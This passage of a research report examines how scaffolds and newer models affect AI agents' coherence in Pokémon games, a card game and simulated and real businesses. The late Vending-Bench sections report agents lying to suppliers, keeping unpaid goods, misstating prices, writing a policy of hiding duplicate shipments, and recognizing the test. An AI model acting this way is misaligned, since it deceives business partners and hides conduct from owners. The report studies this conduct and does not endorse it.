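The 2025 results can't show which model or scaffold was best. Claude needed 35,000 actions to complete a small part of Red, Gemini took about 406 hours to finish Blue, and GPT-5 finished Red in 6,470 steps. The projects defined actions and steps differently, and their scaffolds supplied different information. Zhang also changed Gemini's scaffold during its first run, and he asked viewers not to treat the project as a benchmark.

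### Standard milestones in the PokéAgent Challenge

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test in which agents play Pokémon Emerald from the start to the first gym leader, with 15 milestones on the way. The game keeps running while the model thinks, so slow reasoning adds to the completion time. An average human player needs 1 hour and 22 minutes, and the best human in the comparison took 18 minutes.

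Models with no scaffold completed effectively none of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. *ASH* likewise finds that general-purpose models make almost no progress in Emerald and stall within minutes.

The challenge also tested coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The table compares their setup with those of the two livestreams and the organizers' own scaffold.

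| Scaffold | Help with seeing and moving | Help with remembering and planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Location, walkable tiles, pathfinder | Summaries, knowledge base |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon (Blue) | Grid, text map, route and boulder agents | Summaries, critic |
| Coding agents in the challenge | Map, pathfinder | The agent's own context window |
| Organizers' scaffold | Map, pathfinder, puzzle agent | Stored knowledge, route plan, summaries, agents that check progress |

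The coding agents had a map and a pathfinder but still lost coherence. They often made false assumptions about their progress and couldn't tell where they were in the sequence of milestones. The same models completed the route in the organizers' scaffold, where Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 2 hours and 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished every time, but took between 6 hours and 25 minutes and 20 hours and 45 minutes.

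Both kinds of scaffold helped with navigation, so this comparison is some of the better evidence from Pokémon that help with memory and planning matters. The organizers' scaffold has a separate agent that checks whether an objective is complete before the main agent can move on. This check seems especially relevant because it guards against the mistake the coding agents made. But that scaffold also has specialists for battles and puzzles, so we can't attribute the whole difference to memory and planning.

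The competition held with the challenge shows that an agent may not need much memory of its own to play well. Six of 22 teams finished the route. The fastest, Heatz, took 40 minutes and 13 seconds with small neural networks trained on scripts that a language model had written. A team called Deepest needed the fewest steps, 649 against 1,608 for Heatz. Its agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept saved memories from only the last ten turns so that old information wouldn't pile up. It could manage with so little because the team had given it a guidebook with advice for each milestone, including which creature to choose at the start, so people had already done much of the long-range planning.

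Karten and colleagues also noticed that model families tended to fail in different ways. Claude models followed false information in their context for long periods, Gemini models switched back and forth between conflicting goals, and GPT models stuck to poor plans for hours or days. Checking whether a goal is complete might help with some of these failures, but it wouldn't stop an agent from pursuing the wrong goal.

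### How Continual Harness revises a scaffold

During the Gemini livestreams, a person watched the agent fail and then rewrote its scaffold. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, handed that job to the model. They treat a scaffold H as four parts:

H = (p, G, K, M)

Here p is the system prompt, G the set of sub-agents, K the skills and M the memory. A skill can be a piece of advice or a program, such as one that finds a route between two points.

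They compared three kinds of scaffold:

- The **minimal scaffold** has a screenshot, a text map of the tiles on and just beyond the screen, the game's buttons and a generic prompt. It has no sub-agents, stored memory or ready-made skills.
- The **expert scaffold** was built by hand and adds a pathfinder, a damage calculator, a chart of which creatures are strong against which, specialist agents and a list of objectives.
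- The **self-revising scaffold** starts out minimal and changes as the agent plays.

After a warm-up period, a second call to the same model reads the most recent stretch of play at fixed intervals. This reviser looks for signs of failure, such as walking in circles, tool calls that don't work, objectives that have stalled and places the agent hasn't explored. It then goes through the four parts of the scaffold in turn:

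1. It rewrites the system prompt to address the failures it found.
2. It creates sub-agents for jobs that keep coming up, edits those that fail and deletes those that haven't been useful.
3. It turns successful sequences of actions into skills and repairs code that crashed.
4. It adds missing facts to memory, updates old ones and lowers the priority of facts about areas the agent has left.

The result is a set of edits Δ, and the next step uses the revised scaffold:

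Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ Δ

The symbol ⊕ means that the new prompt replaces the old one, while individual entries in the other three parts are added, changed or removed. The agent can also make such edits itself between revisions.

Many earlier methods for improving prompts run a complete episode, revise the prompt and start again from the beginning. They can't easily address a problem that arises only after 50,000 steps, because the agent may never get that far. Continual Harness makes its changes during the run, so the agent can try the repaired tool on the problem that broke it. An agent running a shop would also need changes made during the run, because the owner can't restart the business after each mistake.

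### Lower costs for a strong model, worse play for a weak one

Karten, Zhang and colleagues measured progress in Emerald by 31 milestones up to the third gym and let each run last 24 hours. The table gives the median share of milestones reached and the median amount spent on the model.

| Gemini model | Minimal scaffold | Self-revising scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
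| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3% to 13%, for similar or higher cost |

The Pro figure comes from runs that started from scratch. The Flash figure comes from runs that inherited a scaffold from an earlier game and kept revising it. The Flash-Lite range covers every self-revising version.

Pro's improvement is mainly in cost. With 31 milestones, the step from 98% to 100% is only about half a milestone, but the cost fell by 40%, which raised Pro from about 0.14 milestones per dollar to 0.24. Two other self-revising versions, which inherited a scaffold, cost between $110 and $140, so the saving doesn't depend on one particular setup.

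The test also couldn't have shown much of a delay in breakdown for Pro, because Pro was still making progress near the last milestone with the minimal scaffold. Emerald has eight gyms and the test stopped at the third, so it would have missed any later breakdown.

Flash spent 40% more to get about one milestone further, and its other self-revising versions had more variable results. Flash-Lite dropped from about six milestones to between one and four. Karten and colleagues conclude that a model must reach some minimum level of ability before self-revision helps. That fits the data, but Flash-Lite both played the game and revised the scaffold, so it may have written bad tools or been unable to use good ones. Giving Flash-Lite a scaffold that Pro had written would help show which. Either explanation is a reason for developers using a cheap model to test the simple scaffold first.

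The 98% is also surprising next to the PokéAgent Challenge, in which models without a scaffold got almost nowhere. The minimal scaffold has a text map, but no stored memory or sub-agents. The game also waited for the model to respond, and Pro was a newer model than those in the challenge. Nobody has separated these causes, but a map of the nearby tiles may account for much of the progress that people credit to more elaborate scaffolds.

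### Better routes, little-used memories

The reviser's clearest success was in navigation. Karten and colleagues compared routes from the best tenth of its navigation skills with the shortest possible ones. Early in a run, these routes took nearly 50% more button presses than the shortest ones, but the excess soon fell below 10%. The average skill probably did worse, since the comparison included only the best.

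They attribute most of the advantage over the minimal scaffold to the skill library, which is mostly pathfinding programs. The immediate benefit of a shorter route favored adding these programs during revision. The self-revising agent still trailed the expert scaffold mainly inside gyms, where it had to handle long conversations and many-turn battles.

Memory contributed less. Every prompt listed the titles of all stored memories, but the agent had to request an entry to read it. Agents that started from scratch wrote many entries and rarely looked at them again. Those that inherited a memory store consulted it more in difficult places, such as a cave in Red and a gym in Emerald, though most entries still went unread. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had treated its daily summaries in Vending-Bench the same way. Most of the skills the Pokémon agents wrote also went unused.

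Sub-agents may have done more for coherence. Sub-agents that handled menus or conversations used about a tenth as much text per step as the main agent. After most of these handoffs, the main agent either returned to what it had been doing or reached a milestone within ten steps. Karten and colleagues didn't run the same agent without sub-agents, so they can't say how often it would have lost its place.

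The researchers also trained a smaller open-weight model, Gemma 4, while its scaffold was changing. After every 256 steps, another model scored the play, and Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied better actions for the weak stretches. The researchers trained Gemma on those actions before it continued from the same point in the game. Without training, Gemma didn't get past its starting milestone, but it did in five training runs. However, the published curves show only runs that advanced, and the model and scaffold changed together, so these results can't isolate the scaffold's contribution.

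### A thousand turns in a menu

Letting the agent rewrite its own tools led to one of the best-documented loops in any long run. For Pokémon Yellow Legacy, a modified version of an older game, Zhang had dropped the hand-written specialists and instead let Gemini create its own sub-agents, write tools and edit a notepad.

On August 29, 2025, the agent decided to use Fly, a move that carries the player to a town chosen from a list, to reach the Power Plant. It kept overshooting in the menu for picking a creature, so it deleted an old menu tool and wrote a new one called fly_menu_navigator. It then saved an instruction to itself: "I must use the fly_menu_navigator tool as intended and trust its output."

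The tool never ran. To start this kind of tool, the agent had to enter "tool" in the field for button presses, but it entered "Down" because it expected to scroll down the list. The program ignored the request for the tool, pressed Down and returned control. The agent saw the cursor move and took this as proof that the tool was working.

The agent sent the same request 842 times. Its reasoning during the loop looked careful. A required self-assessment included a heading for untested assumptions, and the agent wrote "I am mindful of confirmation bias" but then continued as before. The assumption it planned to test, that the Power Plant was on the list, was also false.

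After 1,003 turns and about three and a half hours, the agent noticed that the cursor was back at Lavender Town, its starting point. It concluded that the Power Plant wasn't on the list, closed the menu and walked. The list has only about a dozen places, so the cursor had probably passed Lavender Town many times before the agent drew that conclusion.

The agent was trying to fix an ordinary problem, a cursor that went too far, but its fix moved the failure into the scaffold. The note then made the failure harder to find, because it included an instruction to trust the broken part. In the terms used for the simulated shops, a false belief led to a loop. The agent recovered, and the loop took up only about 0.6% of the roughly 172,000 turns it had played by then, but a shop that sent the same supplier 842 orders might not recover so easily.

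Ordinary software could have stopped this loop early. Khanal and colleagues' limit on identical calls would have caught it almost at once. The program could also have returned an error instead of ignoring the tool request. More self-assessment seems less promising, since the agent was already assessing itself. Waiting for it to write a better tool wouldn't have worked. Karten and colleagues observed that the agent mostly wrote new tools in the first 50 to 200 turns of a problem and stopped after about 500.

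Self-revision may have worked better in battles. Gemini repeatedly rewrote the instructions for its battle agent while it was losing to the Elite Four, the opponents at the end of the game. It first added rules, then split them among several checks, and it beat the final champion on the fourth attempt. But there was no comparison run with fixed instructions, so Gemini might have won by then without the rewrites.

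### When an agent inherits its scaffold

A scaffold that took thousands of steps to build could save time if reused in the next run. *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, tested five scaffold configurations with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24-hour runs. These are probably the five in Continual Harness: minimal, expert, self-revising from scratch, inherited and frozen, and inherited but still being revised.

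Self-revised scaffolds were at least as efficient as the expert scaffold for about the first 80% of the benchmark. Inheriting a scaffold sped up the early game by as much as 20%, but runs with a frozen scaffold then got worse as the game became harder. According to the thesis, this is evidence that a scaffold has to keep adapting.

Of the Pokémon results, this one comes closest to showing that revision delays breakdown, because the difference appears late in the run. But a frozen scaffold may lack tools for problems that the earlier run never solved well, which would make the agent slower without making it incoherent. Agents also got far despite the decline. In Continual Harness, both versions with an inherited scaffold reached 96% to 100% of Emerald's milestones with Pro.

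Continued revision can also make a working scaffold worse. In Pokémon Red, agents that inherited a scaffold and kept revising it wrote new sub-agents, and only about 6% of their sub-agent calls went to the inherited ones. The new sub-agents hadn't gone through the same cycle of failure and repair, and they succeeded less often.

It isn't clear how much this hurt performance. Karten and colleagues write in their main text that these agents reached every milestone on Red more efficiently than agents that started from scratch. In an appendix, they describe the same agents falling behind those that started from scratch, and then behind the minimal scaffold. Both passages refer to the same graph. If the appendix is right, the reviser replaced tested parts with untested ones. Karten and colleagues suggest making the agent favor inherited sub-agents, or deleting new ones that duplicate them.

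### A card game without a map

Cheng and colleagues used the card game Slay the Spire 2, which avoids most of the problem with vision because the program describes the cards, enemies and legal moves in text. A game still requires hundreds of connected decisions about which cards to collect, when to fight and how much health to risk.

For each decision, Cheng and colleagues' scaffold builds a new prompt instead of showing the model a growing history. The prompt contains fixed instructions, the current state, the relevant rules, summaries of past games and strategic skills. Each skill is a piece of advice with a trigger, so advice about a boss appears when the agent faces one. Because the parts are separate, the researchers could turn them on and off.

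Gemini 3.1 Pro won 3 of 10 games with the most basic version and 4 of 10 with a fuller prompt but no skills or past games. It won 6 of 10 with skills that people had written, and 6 of 10 with skills the system had produced by filling in templates. With summaries of past games added to the hand-written skills, it still won 6. The skills look more useful than the summaries, but the gap between 3 wins and 6 could easily be chance (a p-value of about 0.37). Together, the versions with skills won 18 of 30 games and those without won 7 of 20, but the p-value is still about 0.15.

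Even a real difference here would show only that the agent performed better, not that it stayed coherent for longer, since an agent can play sensibly for three hours and still lose because it chose weak cards. The skills were also fixed during these games, so the experiment tests stored strategy rather than self-revision.

The scaffold that Cheng and colleagues developed with Gemini didn't reliably help other models. It raised Qwen 3.6 27B's average score from 14.6 to 26.9 but lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won any of its five games with or without the scaffold.

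Cheng and colleagues also ran two publicly available agents that keep adding to one long conversation. Both used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each lost all five of its games. In the longest run, the prompt grew to about 500,000 tokens, while the text that Cheng and colleagues' scaffold assembled for each major decision stayed at around 5,000. The results fit Google's observation about Gemini repeating old actions, but they don't test prompt length alone, because the agents differed in many other ways and one kept attempting invalid moves. An agent with a 30% chance of winning each game would also lose five in a row about 17% of the time.

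In a separate set of games, the agent moved to a higher difficulty level after each win and tried again after each loss. Versions that updated their memories and skills between games got as far as attempting levels 6 to 8, while those without updates stopped at levels 2 to 4. This is the result most favorable to self-revision, though an agent that plays more games has more chances to advance.

The system that wrote skills from the agent's own mistakes was much stricter than the one in Yellow Legacy. Before saving a new skill, it replayed the decision three times with the skill's advice. The skill had to help in at least two replays and do no harm in any, then pass further checks for overlap with existing skills. Most candidates failed or were merged into older skills. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure what this filter contributed. In Yellow Legacy, though, one trial call to fly_menu_navigator,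 with the program confirming whether the tool had run, would have exposed the mistake before the agent saved a note telling itself to trust the tool.

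## Separating the scaffold's effect from a newer model's

Claudius ran on three successive Claude models while Anthropic was giving it customer records and adding checks, so we can't tell from its results which change helped. To separate the two effects, a developer has to run the older model in the new scaffold and the newer model in the old one. Few of the experiments on long runs have done this.

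### Four versions to compare

Suppose a vending agent with an older model and a thin scaffold, little more than a ReAct loop, lasts 60 days before it breaks down. Another version, with a newer model and a thick scaffold that includes notes, records and checks, lasts 180 days. The table adds the other two combinations: the older model with the thick scaffold, and the newer model with the thin one. All the numbers are invented.

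| | Thin scaffold | Thick scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 days | 90 days |
| Newer model | 120 days | 180 days |

The scaffold's share of the 120 extra days depends on which change the developer makes first. If the scaffold comes first, it adds 30 days and the newer model adds 90, but if the model comes first, each adds 60. The ratios are the same in either order. The scaffold multiplies the agent's lifetime by 1.5 with either model, and the newer model doubles it with either scaffold, so together they triple it.

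Real results are rarely this neat. The following ratio measures how far they depart from simple multiplication:

k = (newer model, thick × older model, thin) / (newer model, thin × older model, thick)

In the example, k is 1. If k is above 1, the newer model benefits proportionally more from the scaffold, perhaps because it writes better notes. If k is below 1, the gains from the model and the scaffold partly overlap, for example because the scaffold corrects a weakness that the newer model no longer has.

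Most leaderboards run every model in the same scaffold, so they don't measure the scaffold's effect. If that scaffold includes notes, part of a newer model's lead may come from using the notes better.

### Later models on the original Vending-Bench

After the original experiment, Andon Labs tested newer models in the same simulated business during 2025, and some lasted far longer. Grok 4 finished with an average net worth of about $4,700 and kept selling for more than 300 simulated days, compared with $2,218 and 102 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Grok 4's worst run ended above $3,000, while Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run.

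Claude Opus 4 kept selling for only about 130 days, but it used about 15 messages per simulated day and reached the 2,000-message limit at about that point. Grok 4 used about six a day, so it got much further through the year. The number of days understates how much Opus 4 improved on Sonnet, which often stopped before using all its messages.

These results are good evidence that a newer model can delay breakdown without a new scaffold. But all the models had the same three memory tools, so part of the improvement could have come from newer models using those tools better.

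### The rules of Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs has since replaced the original test with Vending-Bench 2, which has the same starting money and daily fee. A run lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and the score is how much money the agent has at the end.

Suppliers can now quote unreasonable prices or advertise one deal and deliver another. Even honest suppliers bargain hard, deliveries can be late, and a supplier that has been reliable for months can go out of business. Customers can demand refunds at any time. Andon Labs also added what it calls proper note-taking and reminder systems.

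*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a secondhand summary of Andon Labs' page, gives two more rules. The program trims the visible history at 69,000 tokens, and the agent pays $100 per million output tokens. A 200-token note would cost two cents, but an agent that deliberates at length before every decision would lose a noticeable part of its profit. Andon Labs puts output at 60 to 100 million tokens per run, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000 at that price. Few agents could pay that and still make a profit, so the count probably includes text that the agent isn't charged for.

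The two versions differ in too many ways for anyone to compare their scores:

| | Original | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 2,000 messages | One simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages |
| Score | Cash plus unsold stock | Cash only |
| Visible history | 30,000 tokens | 69,000 tokens |
| Planning tools | Scratchpad, key-value store, vector database | Improved notes and reminders |
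| Added difficulties | None of those on the right | Dishonest suppliers, supplier closures, refund demands |

A longer run raises the final balance even if the agent's decisions are no better, while dishonest suppliers lower it. The best score in Vending-Bench 2 is about seven times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average in the original, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the model, the extra days or the new reminders. Running an older model in the new version would answer part of the question. To isolate the effect of the planning tools, Andon Labs would also have to run some models in Vending-Bench 2 without them.

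### The 2026 scores

The table shows average final balances in Vending-Bench 2 by model family. Most come from Andon Labs' September leaderboard and its report on three later models, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 scores come from an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

| Family | Average final balance |
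|---|---|
| Gemini | 4 Carbon: $16,484 |
| GPT | 5.5: $7,524; 5.6 Sol: $9,619; 6 Sol: $14,428; 6 Astra: $15,515 |
| Claude Opus | 4.6: $8,018; 4.7: $10,937; 5: $11,182; 5.5: $9,235 |
| Grok | 4.3: $35; 4.5: $3,887; 4.6: $9,047; 4.7: $10,537 |
| Claude Fable | 5.1: $5,422; 5.2: $9,628 |
| GLM | 5.2: $8,314; 5.3: $8,164 |

Most model families have made large gains. Grok 4.3 lost nearly all of its starting money, and three versions later Grok made about $10,000. A line that Andon Labs fitted through the record-setting models rises by $822 a month, but it leaves out every release that did not set a record.

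The differences between models at the top of the table may have little to do with breakdown. Andon Labs writes that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices from suppliers. The steady tool use is evidence of coherence. But once several models work steadily to the end, the one that pays less for cola will finish ahead, and its lead reflects higher output rather than greater coherence.

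Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI. Gemini 4 Carbon made only 26% of that.

Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 made $1,947 less than Opus 5, which is within the leaderboard's margin of plus or minus $2,094 for Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol made $4,809 more than GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap much larger than the $1,338 margin on the older model's score.

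### Why some newer models earned less

Newer models do not always score higher, which suggests that they are not simply more coherent. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8 as a step back in performance from earlier models. In a 2026 conference talk, Petersson said the drop surprised the team so much that they first suspected a fault in their benchmark. He connected the drop to Anthropic's account that it had removed part of the model's training meant to develop business skills.

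His explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, Opus 4.8 could have been as coherent as its predecessor and still made less money because it was worse at business. A developer who upgraded to it while adding a memory tool might have seen profits fall and wrongly blamed the tool.

Claude Fable 5.2 recognized that it was in a test and remembered details from the Vending-Bench paper, including that each product has a reference price and a base level of sales. According to 新智元, it suspected that supplier closures and customer complaints were part of the test. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and paid 40% more than others for the same goods. Its memory also fell behind. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to the model's caution.

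The Vending-Bench paper has been public since early 2025, so newer models may have been trained on it. That would be another difference between older and newer models that is unrelated to coherence. Fable 5.2 doesn't seem to have benefited from what it retained of the paper, but another model might.

Newer models may also earn more by doing things the owner would object to. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods it had never paid for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that the old one had charged about 21% less than it really had. In another run, a supplier matched a similar invented quote.

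Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. This is competent use of a memory tool, since the agent recorded a rule it could follow for the rest of the year. A test that counts only notes and profits would score it as an improvement. In a real shop, the owner might not find out about the policy until the supplier got in touch.

### Changing the model in a real business

The Stockholm café shows why a change of model in a real business is hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the café first, ordered too much stock and lost about $6,000 before fixed costs. It was also easy to fool. When a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, the model explained how to ask a barista to apply it. Andon Labs then replaced it with GPT-5.5, and results improved modestly.

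Petersson cautions against treating this as a comparison of the two models. Gemini was in charge during the opening, when newspaper coverage brought unusual demand, and GPT-5.5 took over a quieter business. GPT-5.5 also seemed to make the opposite mistake when it turned down an influencer who claimed 17,000 followers and offered to promote the café in return for something free. Petersson thought the deal might have been worth it.

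Andon Market has the same problem because three Claude models ran the shop in less than four months. By late June, it had taken in $17,194 and spent $15,744 on tokens alone.

Andon Labs is trying to solve this by copying the state of a real business into a simulation, where it can test different models repeatedly in the same situation. In one early test, it replayed a message from a listener asking one of its AI-run radio stations to play "Erika", a marching song of the Nazi-era German army. In 25 trials each, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused.

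The method works well for single decisions, because everything except the model stays fixed. To test a scaffold the same way, a developer could restore the café to the morning of the 99% discount and run both models with and without a rule that checks discounts against a list. A breakdown that develops over several months is harder to replay, because the simulated customers soon have to respond to choices that the real agent never made.

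### Pokémon with an older and a newer model

In one of the closest comparisons of two models in a long game, Joel Zhang, who runs the Gemini livestream, had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro play Pokémon Crystal in the same scaffold. The newer model reached comparable early milestones in about half as many turns and with 60% fewer tokens, so it used about 20% fewer tokens per turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 16,403 turns to win the Fog Badge, the fourth of the game's 16.

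The scaffold can't explain this difference by itself, because both models started with the same one. But it lets the agent keep notes and write its own tools, so the two models were soon working with different scaffolds. If Gemini 3 Pro wrote a better route-finding program on the first day, it would have had a better scaffold for the rest of the game. Giving each model the other's saved notes and tools would help separate skill at playing the game from skill at making tools.

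It also compares one run with another. A single loop like the thousand turns Gemini spent in the Fly menu could explain a noticeable part of the gap. Reaching an early milestone in half as many turns is a gain in output, not coherence, unless the older model lost the extra turns to a breakdown.

Claude's Pokémon Red runs cover more models, but less was held constant between them. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3 Sonnet had failed to leave the house where the game begins, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three gym badges. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 three months later, it said the model kept better memory files and showed a navigation guide that the model had written for itself while playing. A Claude model reportedly finished Red in 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reportedly played from screen images alone.

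A run in which the agent sees the game only through images would be more informative than another completed game, because it would remove the walkable-tile information and pathfinder that the earlier Claude agents had. Notes and summaries could still contribute to the agent's progress, and a second run without them would show how much.

### A thicker scaffold with the same model

METR made the opposite comparison in early 2026, keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold. It measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared each with the same model in one of METR's own simpler scaffolds. Neither Claude Code nor Codex gave a significantly longer time horizon.

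This is evidence that an elaborate scaffold isn't always worth having, since companies have put a great deal of work into these products. But it applies mainly to software tasks that take a few hours and have a clear end. If the job fits in one context window, Codex's automatic summaries can't help much, and neither can a progress file for the next session. METR's scaffolds also already provided the basics, such as a way to run commands and read the results, so the comparison was between a working scaffold and a more elaborate one. By contrast, the Pokémon agents with no scaffold got almost nowhere.

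### Do the two effects multiply?

Andon Labs attributes most of its shops' improvement to better models. The Vending-Bench 2 scores and METR's result support that view. The usual reply is that better models also write more useful notes and choose better tools, so a good scaffold becomes more valuable as models improve. In the formula above, this means that k is at least 1.

Some of the experiments with simulated businesses ran several models with and without a scaffold change, so we can roughly compare the scaffold's effect with the model's. In MerchantBench, adding Hermes multiplied a typical model's final assets by about 1.5. For two of the eight models picked at random, both running in the ReAct loop, the better one typically earned about 1.6 times as much as the other. The choice of scaffold therefore affected earnings about as much as the choice of model.

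The model mattered more than the scaffold for staying active. The sustained window rates of two randomly chosen models typically differed by about 30 percentage points in the ReAct loop. Hermes typically raised or lowered a model's rate by 12 points. All eight models were available in 2026, so these figures don't show how Hermes compares with a year of progress in models.

In MerchantBench, the four models that earned most in the ReAct loop earned 25% more with Hermes, while the other four roughly doubled their earnings, so the results don't suggest that stronger models gained more from the framework. Part of that difference is probably luck. With only three runs each, a model that happened to do badly in the ReAct loop would seem to gain a lot from Hermes.

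In EcoGym, added memory multiplied Gemini 3 Flash's final net worth by 1.55 and Gemini 3 Pro's by 1.41, averaged over the four kinds of memory, so k is about 0.91. Pro, the stronger model, gained more money from memory but a smaller percentage. The runs varied so much that the true k could easily be above or below 1. With no added memory, choosing Pro over Flash multiplied net worth by 1.99, so the choice of model had a larger effect than memory here.

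In Wu and colleagues' customer-service tests, the memory agent raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate by 12% and Claude Opus 4.6's by only about 4%, for a k of about 0.92. Opus started with a higher success rate and made fewer mistakes that a reminder could prevent. The clearest contrary case is Continual Harness, where self-revision made Gemini Pro cheaper to run but made Flash-Lite play worse.

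These results suggest that k depends on what the scaffold requires of the model. A scaffold that the agent has to write itself needs a capable writer, so a better model should benefit more from it. A reminder or a fresh start that makes up for a weakness will help less once a newer model no longer has that weakness. Anthropic's restarts for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, became unnecessary with Opus 4.5.

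Some checks should stay useful for longer. A program that compares orders with the supplier's receipts can catch false entries from any model, though a better model may make fewer of them. A developer who upgrades the model should therefore rerun the old ablations, starting with the parts of the scaffold added to fix the previous model's recurring errors.
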